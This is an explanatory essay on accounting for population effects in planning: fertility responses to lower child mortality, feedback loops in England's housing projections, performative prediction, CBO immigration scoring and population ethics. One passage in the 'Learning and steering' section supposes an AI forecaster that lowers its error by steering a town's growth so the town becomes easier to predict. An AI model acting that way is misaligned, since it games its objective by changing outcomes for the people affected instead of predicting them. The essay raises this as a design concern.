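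Roodman concludes that $r$ is close to 1 where women have about two children, because most couples there plan their families. He suggests 0.33 to 0.5 for places like Niger and Mali, where few couples limit births. The better studies fit this pattern, although the one from Ghana exists only as an incomplete three-page paper. The US figure fits less well. It combines two effects that cancelled out, as safer childbirth led to more births and better infant survival led to fewer.

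Later research on malaria is harder to reconcile. *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility* (Wilde, Apouey and colleagues, 2020) studied the distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets in 35 African countries. The nets reduced the chance of dying before age five by 11.5 percent, and fertility rose by 0.71 children per woman. That would make $r$ negative, meaning that each life saved comes with additional births. But the rise lasted only one to three years before turning into a fall. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Malaria Eradication in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kim, 2025) looked at Tanzania during the same international campaign and found that fertility fell by 9.4 percent. The studies cover different places and periods, and the short-lived rise in the first study suggests that timing explains at least part of the disagreement.

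Over longer periods, births and deaths have often fallen together. Malani and Jacob's *A New Measure of Surviving Children that Sheds Light on Long-term Trends* finds that the number of surviving children per woman in Europe was remarkably constant before the World Wars, even as birth and death rates fell. This is consistent with $r$ being close to 1, but it does not prove that lower mortality caused the fall in births. Roodman notes that in developing countries, births per woman fell from 6.1 to 2.7 between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, while child deaths per woman fell by only 1.6. Even if $r$ were 1, lower mortality could explain less than half of that fall in births.

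The offset also does not occur everywhere. N-IUSSP's *The role of mortality in fertility transition studies* describes countries, home to 3 percent of the world's people, where women have fewer births but better survival has kept the net reproduction rate stable or rising. A planner in such a country should not use a European $r$ of 1.

### Models in which population responds

Most large climate models still take population as an input. Court and McIsaac's *A Representation of the World Population Dynamics for Integrated Assessments Models* reports that the mitigation working group for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment used 31 models to compare 1,184 scenarios, and that population was an input in all of them.

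Court and McIsaac built an alternative model in which world economic output determines the birth rate and the death rates of 14 age groups. It reproduces the growth of world population from 1950 to 2015 well. It projects nearly the same population under three standard scenarios of economic growth, close to the UN's medium projection until 2065 and clearly above it afterwards. When they add the effect of warming on death rates, the model projects between 1 million and 6 million more deaths in 2095–2100, depending on whether warming reaches 2°C or 4°C.

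In the same model, an economic collapse raises death rates but raises birth rates by more, so the population becomes larger and younger. This strange result comes from the assumption that a return to the output of an earlier decade would bring back that decade's birth rate. Court and McIsaac defend the assumption by pointing to the disruption a collapse would cause, but people would still know about contraception. A planner can be right that a plan affects population and still be wrong about the size or direction of the effect.

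Lupi and Marsiglio, in *Population Growth and Climate Change*, changed DICE itself. In their version, population grows according to

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,[1 + n_t - d(T_t)]$$

where the death rate $d$ rises with temperature $T_t$, and the model chooses the birth rate $n_t$ by weighing the benefit people get from having children against the cost of raising them. The social cost of carbon rises substantially compared with the standard version, and a cap on population growth brings it down again. Lupi and Marsiglio warn that models with a fixed population may owe much of their results to that choice.

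Their own model is not entirely free of it, since they also require world population to reach the UN's figure of 11.5 billion in 2100. Whether the cap improves the outcome is also partly a value judgment, because it depends on how the objective values the lives of people who would have been born without the cap.

Population responses can also change the case for a health policy. Kim built an economic model in which parents decide how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. A malaria vaccine that is 75 percent effective raises income per person by 3.9 percent within a generation, partly because parents have fewer children and invest more in each. If Kim holds fertility fixed, the gain drops to 1.85 percent. Reducing deaths without reducing the harm that malaria does to children's learning would lower long-run income per person by 0.4 percent, because the population would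 be larger. Income per person is a poor guide to the value of that result, since it gives no credit for the lives saved. (Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, even model human population growth as a result of how AI systems behave.)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating air pollution-health feedback into climate projections*, added one causal link, from air pollution to deaths. They estimated fine-particle pollution in 186 countries and territories up to 2050 under four scenarios common in climate modelling. For each of six diseases, including stroke and lung cancer, they multiplied the projected death rate by the risk under that scenario's pollution divided by the risk under a middle scenario's. For example, if cleaner air lowered the relative risk of stroke from 1.5 to 1.2, deaths from stroke would fall by a fifth.

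In the cleanest scenario, the adjustment lowered projected deaths between 2020 and 2050 by 10.0 million and raised average life expectancy by 0.23 years. In the most polluted scenario, it raised deaths by 14.6 million and lowered life expectancy by 0.15 years. The conventional projections had left out this 24.6 million difference in deaths between the two scenarios, which is nearly a fifth of the total gap in pollution deaths.

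Liu and colleagues did not add the people saved by cleaner air to later years' headcounts, so the study slightly understates how many people would be exposed to pollution in the clean scenario. They argue that the effect on births would be minimal because most of those saved are old. This argument is reasonable for estimating deaths up to 2050, but it would not work for malaria, which mostly kills young children.

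### How large an effect has to be to matter

Almost every plan changes the population a little, and a planner can't trace every effect. The planner needs to know whether the change is large enough to reverse the ranking of its options. The break-even population change is the smallest difference in population that would do so.

Take the two plans for roads and clinics again, where P gives each of a million people a lifetime welfare of 60 and Q gives each of them 62. With the population fixed, Q is better. Now suppose that P also leads to $x$ extra people, who have a welfare of 60 like everyone else. On the critical-level view, with a threshold of $c$ below 60, P is better if

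$$(1{,}000{,}000 + x)(60-c) > 1{,}000{,}000\,(62-c)$$

which simplifies to

$$x > \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{60-c}$$

On the total view, $c$ is 0, so P ranks above Q if it has more than 33,333 extra people. With a critical level of 20 it needs more than 50,000, and with a critical level of 50 it needs more than 200,000. With a critical level of 60 or above, no number of extra people is enough. No number is enough on the average view either, because adding people at 60 leaves P's average at 60.

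Suppose P includes the building plots that add 36,000 people. P is better than Q on the total view but worse with a critical level of 20, so the planner can no longer rank them without a view about the value of population size. This comparison counts each newcomer as a whole additional life, although a birth, an averted death and a move may differ in value. If P added only 5,000 people, Q would be better on both views, and the planner could safely go back to a single forecast.

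The offset from fewer births also changes how many child deaths P has to prevent to overtake Q on the total view. If P adds people only by preventing child deaths, and each prevented death counts as a whole additional life, it has to prevent more than 33,333 deaths when $r$ is 0, twice as many when $r$ is 0.5, and ten times as many when $r$ is 0.9.

Even a small percentage change in population can matter. If Q gave each person 60.1 rather than 62, P would overtake it on the total view with only 1,667 extra people, less than 0.2 percent of the population. The closer two plans are in welfare per person, the more carefully the planner has to estimate their effects on population.

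The formula assumes that extra people do not make anyone else worse off. Suppose P brings in 40,000 people, which is above the break-even figure on the total view, but they crowd the roads and clinics and lower everyone's welfare to 59. P's total is then 61.4 million, below Q's 62 million. The planner should therefore recalculate welfare per person for each population forecast before comparing the plans.

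### Effects that are hard to predict

The climate modellers Wexler surveyed had a serious reason to keep population fixed, since nobody knew how strongly it would respond. Evidence on bed nets supports them, because their effect on fertility changed direction within a few years. Estimates of $r$ run from below 0 to 5, and a planner free to pick any of them could justify almost any ranking. A bad estimate can also be worse than none. Someone who believed the highest cross-country figure would conclude that saving 1,000 children reduces the population by 4,000.

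Leaving an effect out of the calculation is the same as assuming it is zero. A planner that credits a health programme with saving 1,000 lives and leaves the population unchanged has assumed $r$ is exactly 1. That may be about right in a country where women have two children. In Niger, the programme would add 500 to 670 people, at least in the short term, using Roodman's range for $r$. If $r$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 1, zero extra people is one end of the range and a poor central estimate.

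Zero is a better guess when the planner doesn't know whether an effect is positive or negative. Even then, the planner should test a high and a low response for each option to see whether the ranking changes. If the same plan ranks first in every case, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If not, the planner should report the value at which the ranking changes, so that others can judge whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

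A plan's effects on population are harder to estimate over long periods, because they can grow while the evidence about them gets weaker. If a plan prevented a birth in 1975, it also prevented any children that person would have had in 2000. The planner can model the population's response for as long as the evidence supports it, then give a widening range for later years. Ending the calculation at 2056 would avoid this difficulty, but it would give no weight to anyone born afterwards.

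### Signs of a missed effect

Someone reviewing a plan can often find a missing population effect without building a new model.

- The headcount is identical under every option, even though one option aims to attract workers, help families have children or save lives.
- The plan counts averted deaths as a benefit but doesn't add the survivors to later years' population. Malley, Anenberg and Shindell (2024), in *Improving consistency in estimating future health burdens from environmental risk factors*, note that health studies commonly take population from outside the model, although changes in exposure should affect it.
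- The forecast comes from a source that deliberately leaves out the kind of policy under review. The standard population pathways in climate research, for example, exclude both climate policies and the effects of climate change.
- The population reaches the same figure in the final year whatever happens before then.
- The budget includes schools and water for newcomers, but the benefits cover only the people in the baseline forecast.
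- A model built for the whole world, where migration cancels out, has supplied the method for a single region.

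## Forecasts that change the population they predict

A planner can run a separate forecast for each option and still overlook that a forecast can come true partly because people act on it. If a council expects 20,000 more residents, it releases land for homes, opens schools and adds bus routes, and people who would otherwise have lived elsewhere move in. If it expects no growth, it provides none of this, and newcomers have nowhere to live.

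### England's household projections

England's housing targets used to depend on household projections, which are themselves affected by how many homes get built. Demographers make these projections by estimating what share of each age group in a population projection heads a household. Suppose a district has 10,000 people aged 25 to 34, and 40 percent of them head a household, which makes 4,000 households. If builders complete too few homes, more of these people stay with their parents, and the share might fall to 35 percent, or 3,500 households. The next projection starts from the lower share, so the council plans for 500 fewer homes and the shortage continues.

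In 2018 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) projected that England would gain 165,000 households a year, down from 216,000 in the previous projections. Some commentators concluded that England needed fewer homes than previously thought. In *What our household projections really show*, Pereira explained for the ONS that this didn't follow, because the projections are based on households that formed and leave out people who want their own home but can't get one. If builders complete more homes, more households may form.

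Bramley's *Household Projections and Housing Need* gives three reasons for the fall. Life expectancy was no longer rising as it used to, the statisticians expected less immigration after Brexit, and they now took their trends in household formation only from 2001 to 2011, a decade of expensive housing and financial crisis. Only the last reason involves housing, so the fall is weak evidence of a loop. Bramley's better evidence is from statistical models and 25 years of regional trends, which show that fewer young adults form households where homes are scarce and expensive. Bramley estimates that letting the missing households form over 15 years would require another 69,000 homes a year.

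Since 2017, the government had set targets with a national formula that took each area's household projection and raised it where homes were least affordable. When the lower projections came out, ministers proposed ignoring them, and by 2024 the formula was using figures a decade old. Using the old figures prevented new housing shortages from lowering the targets, but any shortage already reflected in those figures still lowered them.

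The housing ministry's *Our plan to get Britain Building again* (MHCLG, 2024) called this a "circularity problem". Low rates of building had led to low household growth, which then justified low targets. The ministry proposed a formula that left out household projections and raised Oxford's target by 38 percent and Cambridge's by 56 percent. To meet the new targets, Oxford would have to build 141 percent more homes a year than it had been building, and Cambridge 70 percent more.

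### Targets based on existing homes

Ministers adopted the new approach that December, with a stronger adjustment for affordability than they had first proposed. According to UK Parliament's *Building the homes we need* (2024), it raised the national total from 300,000 to 370,000 homes a year, and councils must use it as the basis for their local plans. MHCLG's *Draft National Planning Policy Framework* (2025) sets out the formula:

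$$\text{homes per year} = 0.008 \times S \times \left[1 + 0.95 \times \frac{a-5}{5}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the number of homes already in the area, and $a$ is the ratio of house prices to local earnings, averaged over five years. If the ratio is 5 or below, the bracket is 1. A district with 50,000 homes has a target of 400 new homes a year if its ratio is 5, and 780 if its ratio is 10.

The new formula still responds to building, but differently. If the district with a ratio of 10 builds 1,000 extra homes, its annual target rises by about 16 homes. If it builds nothing, its baseline stays the same, whereas under the old approach its target could eventually have fallen. A shortage that pushes the ratio from 10 to 11 now raises the target from 780 to 856.

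Turley's *The standard method of assessing housing need* (2026), which a planning consultancy produced with a developers' association, shows that building has only a small effect on assessed need from year to year. When the ministry updated its count of existing homes in May 2026, assessed need rose in all but three of England's 296 authorities, by an average of 10 homes a year. The national total was 371,135, 49 percent more than England built in its best recent year.

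Critics mostly object to where the homes would go. The old formula added 35 percent in the 20 largest cities, and Rural Services Network's *Review of NPPF consultation responses* (2024) argues that removing that increase should not reduce the supply planned in those cities. MHCLG also reported divided views on making the formula mandatory and requests for clearer rules on when a lack of suitable land justifies a lower number.

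London Forum's *Household Projections and Housing Targets* (2025) compares the government's housing targets with the latest household projections. London's target is 88,000 homes a year, more than twice the projected increase of 36,600 households. The targets for Richmond and Bromley, in outer London, are between 400 and 500 percent above projected household growth, while the target for Tower Hamlets, in inner London, is 29 percent below it. London Forum agrees with the government's decision to drop projections from the formula, but wants them to inform the detailed assessment of each borough's needs. That seems reasonable, because the projections contain information about births, deaths and ageing that a count of existing homes does not.

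The government has kept the formula. In December 2025 the housing minister told Parliament that household projections had been too volatile for councils to plan over 10 to 15 years (Hansard, *Housing Development*, 2025). Pennycook (2026), in *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system*, announced a new national planning framework on 17 August 2026. MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026) confirms that the annex with the formula stays as drafted. The old projections still have some influence, because the ministry's 2025 check on whether each area has built enough over the past three years uses the previous version of the formula (MHCLG, *Housing Delivery Test 2025 measurement technical note*).

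### When a forecast can come true

Across England as a whole, building extra homes mostly changes how people divide into households, but in a single town it also changes how many people live there.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Some forecasts do defeat themselves. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to watch it.

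In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that an accurate public forecast is often possible all the same. Let $f$ be the published forecast and $R(f)$ the outcome that follows once people have acted on it. A forecast is self-consistent if it comes true when people act on it:

$$R(f) = f$$

They proved that at least one such forecast exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose a town's population must end up between 0 and some maximum $M$. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of $M$, so the gap $R(f) - f$ is zero or positive at $f = 0$ and zero or negative at $f = M$. Because $R$ is continuous, the gap changes without jumps, so it must be zero for some forecast between 0 and $M$, inclusive.

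The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the actual population jump. Suppose a ministry subsidises any town with a forecast below 100,000, and that the town would grow to 105,000 with the subsidy and shrink to 95,000 without it. Every forecast below 100,000 leads to 105,000 and every other forecast leads to 95,000, so no forecast comes true.

### A town with three accurate forecasts

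Even a continuous response can cause trouble, because several forecasts may come true. Suppose a town has 100,000 people, and its council will build homes, schools and roads to match the forecast for 2056. If the forecast is 90,000 or less, the council closes schools and approves almost no homes, and the town ends up with 80,000 people. If the forecast is 110,000 or more, the council builds a new district and the town ends up with 120,000. In between, the outcome rises in a straight line:

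$$R(f) = 2f - 100{,}000 \qquad \text{for } 90{,}000 \le f \le 110{,}000$$

Forecasts of 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 would each come true if published. The 100,000 forecast is unstable, because between 90,000 and 110,000 each extra person in the forecast adds two people to the outcome, so the outcome is twice as far from 100,000 as the forecast was. The table shows what happens if the forecaster starts 1,000 below or above 100,000 and then repeatedly publishes the last outcome as the new forecast.

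| Forecast | Starting too low | Starting too high |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| Second | 98,000 | 102,000 |
| Third | 96,000 | 104,000 |
| Fourth | 92,000 | 108,000 |
| Fifth | 84,000 | 116,000 |
| Sixth | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Two forecasters who initially disagree by 2,000 people end up 40,000 apart, and both forecasts turn out to be exactly right. By contrast, the next update corrects a small error in a forecast of 80,000 or 120,000.

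The table assumes that the town responds to forecasts in the same way each time, but a town that has built homes for 116,000 people won't lose all those homes when the forecast drops. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the basic theory, in which the response depends only on the current forecast, from versions in which earlier forecasts also affect it. The effect of earlier forecasts would probably make growth harder to reverse, so a forecast that is too high could affect the town for longer than one that is too low.

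The forecasts of 80,000 and 120,000 both have an error of zero, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy. It still has to publish a number, and whichever it chooses will become the town's population. Publishing 100,000, the current population, is also a choice, and the least reliable of the three, though it might seem the safest. To choose well, somebody has to consider how people would live in a town of each size, and how the other 40,000 would live, or whether they would exist, if the population were 80,000.

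### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Machine learning has the same problem when engineers retrain a model on data that the model has influenced. Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. All three forecasts for the town are stable in this sense, including 100,000, because a forecaster who published 100,000 and saw 100,000 would have no reason to change it. A forecast can therefore be performatively stable even if small errors around it grow.

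According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this can't happen if people respond weakly enough to the model, because repeated retraining then leads to a single stable model from any starting point. For a population forecast scored by its squared error, "weakly enough" means that an extra person in the forecast always adds less than one person to the outcome. If each extra person added half a person, an error of 8,000 would shrink to 4,000 at the next update and then to 2,000. In the town, each adds two, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

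A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after people had responded to it. Without chance events, the town's three forecasts are all optimal as well as stable, because none has any error. But a stable forecast may not be optimal when some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Suppose that if the town were small, it would depend on one factory, and its population would be either 70,000 or 90,000 with equal probability. If it were large, it would have many employers and a population of either 118,000 or 122,000, again with equal probability. Forecasts of 80,000 and 120,000 would still be stable and right on average, but the first would miss by 10,000 and the second by only 2,000, so the first would no longer be optimal.

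Let $E(g;f)$ be the expected squared error of forecast $g$ in a town that has responded to forecast $f$. A forecast $f$ is stable if no other forecast $g$ has $E(g;f) < E(f;f)$, and optimal if no other $g$ has $E(g;g) < E(f;f)$. The forecaster can check stability using only data from the town as it is. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimal forecast requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative, which is usually much harder.

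### Learning and steering

A forecaster can reduce its error either by predicting the present situation better or by changing the situation into one that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and separate them as follows, where $f$ is the old forecast and $g$ the new one:

$$E(g;g) = \underbrace{E(g;f)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\left[E(g;g) - E(g;f)\right]}_{\text{steering}}$$

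Suppose the forecaster replaces 80,000 with 120,000. If the town did not respond, the new forecast would miss by 30,000 or 50,000, and its expected squared error would be 1,700 million, compared with 100 million for the old forecast. Because the town does respond, the error is only 4 million. The whole improvement therefore comes from the forecast's effect on the town's population.

This can happen without the forecaster intending it. An engineer could train an AI model to minimise its error, measured after its forecasts are published, and find that it forecasts growth for towns like this one. The model would have added 40,000 people because a large town is easier to predict, which is not a good reason to make a town larger. Designers can try to remove this incentive, but only once they notice that the model's forecasts affect its score by changing the population.

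### Accurate forecasts that are not worth having

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if outcomes stay within a fixed range, a forecaster can always make forecasts that are right on average, both overall and within chosen groups. This is true even if the response to the forecast has jumps. Algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently from data, though the forecaster may need to choose at random between several numbers.

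If the ministry that subsidises towns with forecasts below 100,000 is forecasting for many similar towns, it can publish 99,999 for a random half of them and 100,000 for the rest. The first half grows to 105,000 and the second shrinks to 95,000. The forecasts and the outcomes both average almost exactly 100,000, but every forecast is wrong by about 5,000.

In Perdomo's example, an event either happens or doesn't. If the published probability is 50 percent or less, the true probability turns out one percentage point higher than the published one, and otherwise one point lower, so no fixed forecast is right. Choosing at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher figure is right on average, but the event then has about a 50 percent chance of happening, and the mean squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Publishing 0 or 100 percent would reduce the error to 0.01.

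Perdomo concludes that accuracy of this kind is achievable but often undesirable, and that a good predictor has to steer the outcome. "Undesirable" here means that the predictions are poor, not that the event is bad for anyone. The example also shows why reducing error is not enough. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent have the same error, but the first makes the event very unlikely and the second makes it almost certain. If the event were the closure of a town's last school, its residents would care which one the forecaster published.

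The theorem is also less useful for population forecasts than for websites, because Perdomo's guarantee gets tighter as the forecaster observes more outcomes. A website's operator can observe millions of outcomes in a day, while a council that forecasts its population for 2056 will observe only one, thirty years later.

### Detecting the loop

A good track record can't rule out a feedback loop, because self-fulfilling forecasts also come true. Someone who saw that the town's population had reached the forecast 120,000 might credit the forecaster's understanding of the town, even if the forecast had helped cause that result.

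To find out whether a forecast will change the population it predicts, a planner can ask who will act on it. The planner can write down what the council would build if the forecast were 90,000 and if it were 110,000, then estimate the population that would result in each case. If the two estimates differ, the forecast affects the population. This is the general test for effects on population, with the choice of forecast treated as one of the options.

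Bramley points out that each household projection for England was lower than the last, while rough sleeping and the use of temporary accommodation increased. If people had needed fewer homes, these problems should have eased.

A change in projection method offers a cleaner test, because it alters the projection without altering the place. Researchers could compare districts where a new method lowered the projection a lot with similar districts where it changed the projection little. If the first group then built fewer homes and gained fewer households, the projection probably caused part of the difference. The 2018 change in England would have been a good test, but it is much less informative because the government decided to disregard the new figures.

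### What a planner can publish instead

The most informative option is to publish the response curve, which shows the expected population at each level of provision. For the town, this would be a short table showing 80,000 people if the council approves almost no homes, 120,000 if it builds the new district, and figures for some levels of building in between. Bramley recommends something similar for England, with forecasts of homelessness, overcrowding and affordability 10 to 15 years ahead under several levels of housebuilding.

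Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss the same remedy for a bank that charges higher interest to customers who seem likely to default, which makes default more likely. The bank could predict the risk at each interest rate, but this would not account for customers who change their behaviour because they know how the model works. Likewise, developers might buy land around the town as soon as they see the figure of 120,000, whatever the council decides. The curve is also hard to estimate, especially for levels of building that the town has never tried.

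A simpler option is to forecast the population without the planned provision. This gives the council a baseline to compare its plans with, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess what the council will do. The forecast becomes misleading if the council treats it as a measure of need. Without new provision the town would have 80,000 people, and planning for 80,000 would limit it to that number. Past trends don't solve the problem either, because they depend on what earlier councils built.

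The council can also choose a population or a number of homes and say openly that it is a target. The draft planning framework takes a similar approach to transport. Planners would decide what kind of place they want and then provide the transport for it, rather than "predict and provide", which means forecasting demand and building enough capacity to meet it. England's housing formula also comes close to setting a target, though the government calls the result "need". Demography doesn't require the 0.8 percent figure, and ministers can be asked to defend it.

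A council with a housing target still needs a forecast. The formula gives Richmond upon Thames a target of 2,464 homes a year, but Turley reports that the borough added an average of 125 a year between 2022 and 2025, and 942 in its best year since 2001. If the council opened enough schools for 2,464 new homes a year, many classrooms would probably stay empty. It can use the target to decide how much land to release, but it needs a forecast of how many homes builders will complete to decide how many teachers to hire.

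## Comparing plans that lead to different numbers of people

Under a convention that dates from 1974, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation normally estimate a bill's cost by holding total output and employment at the levels they expect under current law. This made no sense for S. 744, a 2013 Senate bill that would have let many more people move to the United States. If total employment can't change, somebody must lose a job whenever an immigrant finds one. CBO's *The Economic Impact of S. 744* (2013) calls that result highly implausible, so the analysts let population, employment and taxable pay respond to the bill. They had done the same in 2006 for S. 2611, an immigration bill that CBO expected to add 7.8 million people to the population by 2016.

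### A larger economy with less per person

CBO (2013) expected S. 744 to add 10.4 million residents by 2023 and about 16 million by 2033. About 8 million unauthorised immigrants already living in the country would also have gained legal status, which would not have changed the total. The table gives the central estimates as differences from current law.

| | 2023 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about +3% | about +4% |
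| Gross domestic product (GDP) | +3.3% | +5.4% |
| Gross national product (GNP) | +2.4% | +4.5% |
| GNP per person | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Average wage | −0.1% | +0.5% |

GDP is the value of everything a country produces. GNP is closer to what its residents earn, because it leaves out most of the profits and interest that go to foreign investors.

In 2023 the country would have had a larger economy but slightly less income per person, because investment in buildings and machines would have lagged behind the larger workforce and the new workers would have earned less on average than existing ones. GNP per person would have stayed below its current-law level through 2031. By 2033 investment would have largely caught up and new inventions would have raised productivity, so GNP would have been higher in total and per person.

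CBO's range for 2033 is −0.2 to +0.6 percent, so the small gain per person might be a loss. The range leaves out uncertainty about how much the bill would change the labour force. A planner that ranks policies by total income would choose the bill in either year, while one that ranks them by income per person would choose current law in 2023 and, narrowly, the bill in 2033.

### Whose income counts

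The lower figure for 2023 does not mean that anyone would have become poorer. Suppose a country has 100 people who each earn $50,000. Three migrants who each earned $5,000 abroad arrive and now earn $20,000 each, and the incomes of the original 100 rise to $50,100 each. All 103 people are better off, but average income in the country falls from $50,000 to about $49,200. The average for the same 103 people, wherever they live, rises from about $48,700 to $49,200.

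CBO notes that its own figures compare the average for everyone who would live in the country under the bill with the average for a smaller group under current law. It had not estimated the full effect on the smaller group's incomes, so a senator who cared only about people already in the country could not tell from the report whether those people would gain.

That senator counts only the effects on existing residents. Another might also count the migrants, including what they would have earned at home, and perhaps the people they leave behind. Both positions are coherent. The average income of whoever lives in the country is harder to defend as an objective, because it counts migrants only if they come. A government could raise that average by keeping out everyone who would earn less than the average, even when their arrival would benefit both them and everyone already there.

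### Two plans with unequal populations

When plans P and Q led to the same number of people, Q was better on the total, average and critical-level views. Now suppose that P includes a childcare subsidy, and that 1,100,000 people will live in the region under P and 1,000,000 under Q. Average lifetime welfare is still 60 under P and 62 under Q. The extra 100,000 people are children who would not be born under Q.

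| View | P | Q | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 66 million | 62 million | P |
| Average | 60 | 62 | Q |
| Critical level of 20 | 44 million | 42 million | P |
| Critical level of 40 | 22 million | 22 million | Neither |
| Critical level of 50 | 11 million | 12 million | Q |

The critical-level view switches from P to Q at a critical level of 40. To find the switching point $c^*$ for any two plans, divide the difference in total welfare by the difference in the number of people:

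$$c^* = \frac{W_P - W_Q}{N_P - N_Q} = \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 40$$

The plan with more people is better at any critical level below $c^*$.

Suppose the million people who exist under both plans have an average welfare of 60.5 under P and 62 under Q, and the extra 100,000 people under P have 55. A person-affecting view that counts only the million favours Q. A wide person-affecting view could favour P, because it also counts the extra lives, which are worth 5.5 million units in total, while the million lose only 1.5 million under P.

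### Births, deaths and moves

A population table would show the same gap of 100,000 residents if those people had died early under Q or moved away, but the comparison would be different in each case.

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, measures the harm of a death by how much worse it makes the person's whole life. Someone who dies at 40 in one outcome and later in the other exists in both. Suppose the 100,000 have a lifetime welfare of 55 under P. Under Q, they might die early with a lifetime welfare of 30, or live in another region with a lifetime welfare of 50. In both cases, 1,100,000 people exist whichever plan the government chooses.

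| What happens to the 100,000 under Q | Q's total (P has 66 million) | Q's average (P has 60) |
|---|---|---|
| They are never born | 62 million | 62 |
| They die early | 65 million | 59.1 |
| They live elsewhere | 67 million | 60.9 |

If the 100,000 die early, P is better on both views, and if they live elsewhere, Q is better on both. The total and average views rank the plans differently only when the choice of plan changes how many people ever exist. A planner that looked only at residents alive in 2056 could not tell the three cases apart, because the average under Q would be 62 in all of them. In the case where the 100,000 die early, the average would be 62 partly because these less fortunate people had died.

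If an early death left each of the 100,000 with a lifetime welfare of 40, the two plans would tie on the total view. They also tie on the critical-level view, with a critical level of 40, if the 100,000 are never born. The two figures match because that view in effect gives people who never exist a welfare equal to the critical level. Someone choosing a critical level can therefore ask what lifetime welfare would make adding a person neither a gain nor a loss.

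A planner should not credit S. 744 with 10 million additional lives, because migrants exist whether or not they cross the border. The bill's main benefit to migrants is the difference between their lives in the United States and the lives they would have had elsewhere. The planner should also count the effects on the places they leave, if people there have standing.

Most large events combine these changes. Kuruc and colleagues cite Angus Deaton's estimate that China's Great Leap Forward caused about 35 million deaths and prevented perhaps 40 million births. Economists have methods for valuing the deaths, but they disagree about whether the missing births were a further loss. Migration also affects births, because some migrants' children would not have existed if their parents had stayed at home.

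Saving lives also leads to later births. Broome points out that people saved by safer roads go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined welfare will usually be far greater than the benefit to the people saved. Economists routinely leave these descendants out when they estimate the value of road safety. Broome assumes that such effects persist because nothing brings a population back to its earlier path. The evidence that parents have fewer children when fewer children die suggests that this assumption is too strong, at least for saving young children. But if lower birth rates only partly offset the lives saved, there would still be many descendants to count.

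### Why added lives cannot all be neutral

Many people would leave the descendants out on purpose. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and shares it. The intuition covers a wide range of lives, but not lives full of suffering, which most people think it is bad to create.

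A shortage of resources can't explain why we value longer lives but not new ones, even if the world already has too many people and each new person leaves less for everyone else. Broome points out that people who already exist use resources too, and that we spend a great deal on keeping them alive.

The intuition conflicts with two modest assumptions. The first is that "equally good" is transitive, so if outcomes A and B are equally good, and B and C are equally good, then A and C are equally good. The second is that A is better than B if the same people exist in both, one of them has a better life in A and nobody has a worse one.

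Compare three futures for the region that differ only in one possible child:

- In $X$, the child is never born.
- In $Y$, the child has a lifetime welfare of 30.
- In $Z$, the same child has a lifetime welfare of 50.

Suppose that adding the child is neutral at both levels, meaning that the outcome is exactly as good with the child as without. Writing $\sim$ for "equally good" and $\succ$ for "better than", we have

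$$Y \sim X \quad\text{and}\quad X \sim Z, \quad\text{so}\quad Y \sim Z$$

But the same people exist in $Y$ and $Z$, and the child is better off in $Z$, so $Z \succ Y$. This is a contradiction, so there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is exactly neutral.

The total, average and critical-level views all satisfy this limit. The neutral level is 0 on the total view, the existing average on the average view, and the critical level on the critical-level view. A planner that gives no weight to any added life, good or mediocre, violates the limit. In a choice between a cheap scheme that leads to $Y$ and a slightly more expensive one that leads to $Z$, it could count the extra cost and ignore the benefit to the child.

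### Keeping neutrality by giving up some comparisons

Someone who wants to keep the intuition can say that $X$ is neither better nor worse than $Y$, but that the two are not equally good. Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Perhaps neither choice was better, but a slightly more comfortable journey to Britain would not have made joining the Free French the better choice, whereas it would have if the two had been exactly equal. Because "neither better nor worse" is not transitive, the proof no longer produces a contradiction.

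Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels out good and bad effects unrelated to the added person. Suppose the neutral range runs from 20 to 60.

| | Man's welfare | Woman's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 70 | Does not exist |
| Outcome B | 70 | 30 |
| Outcome C | 60 | 55 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a woman whose wellbeing is within the neutral range. C is better than B, because she gains much more than the man loses and the result is more equal. C is therefore not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But the man is worse off in C than in A, and the only other difference is the added woman, whose existence is supposed to be neutral, so we would expect C to be worse than A.

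The problem grows with the number of people added. One way to apply a neutral range is to call one plan better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. With a range from 20 to 60, adding 100,000 people at 55 could offset a loss of up to 3.5 units for each of a million existing residents. Adding a million people at 55 could offset a loss of up to 35 units each, more than half of the residents' welfare. The planner would have to say that neither plan was worse than changing nothing.

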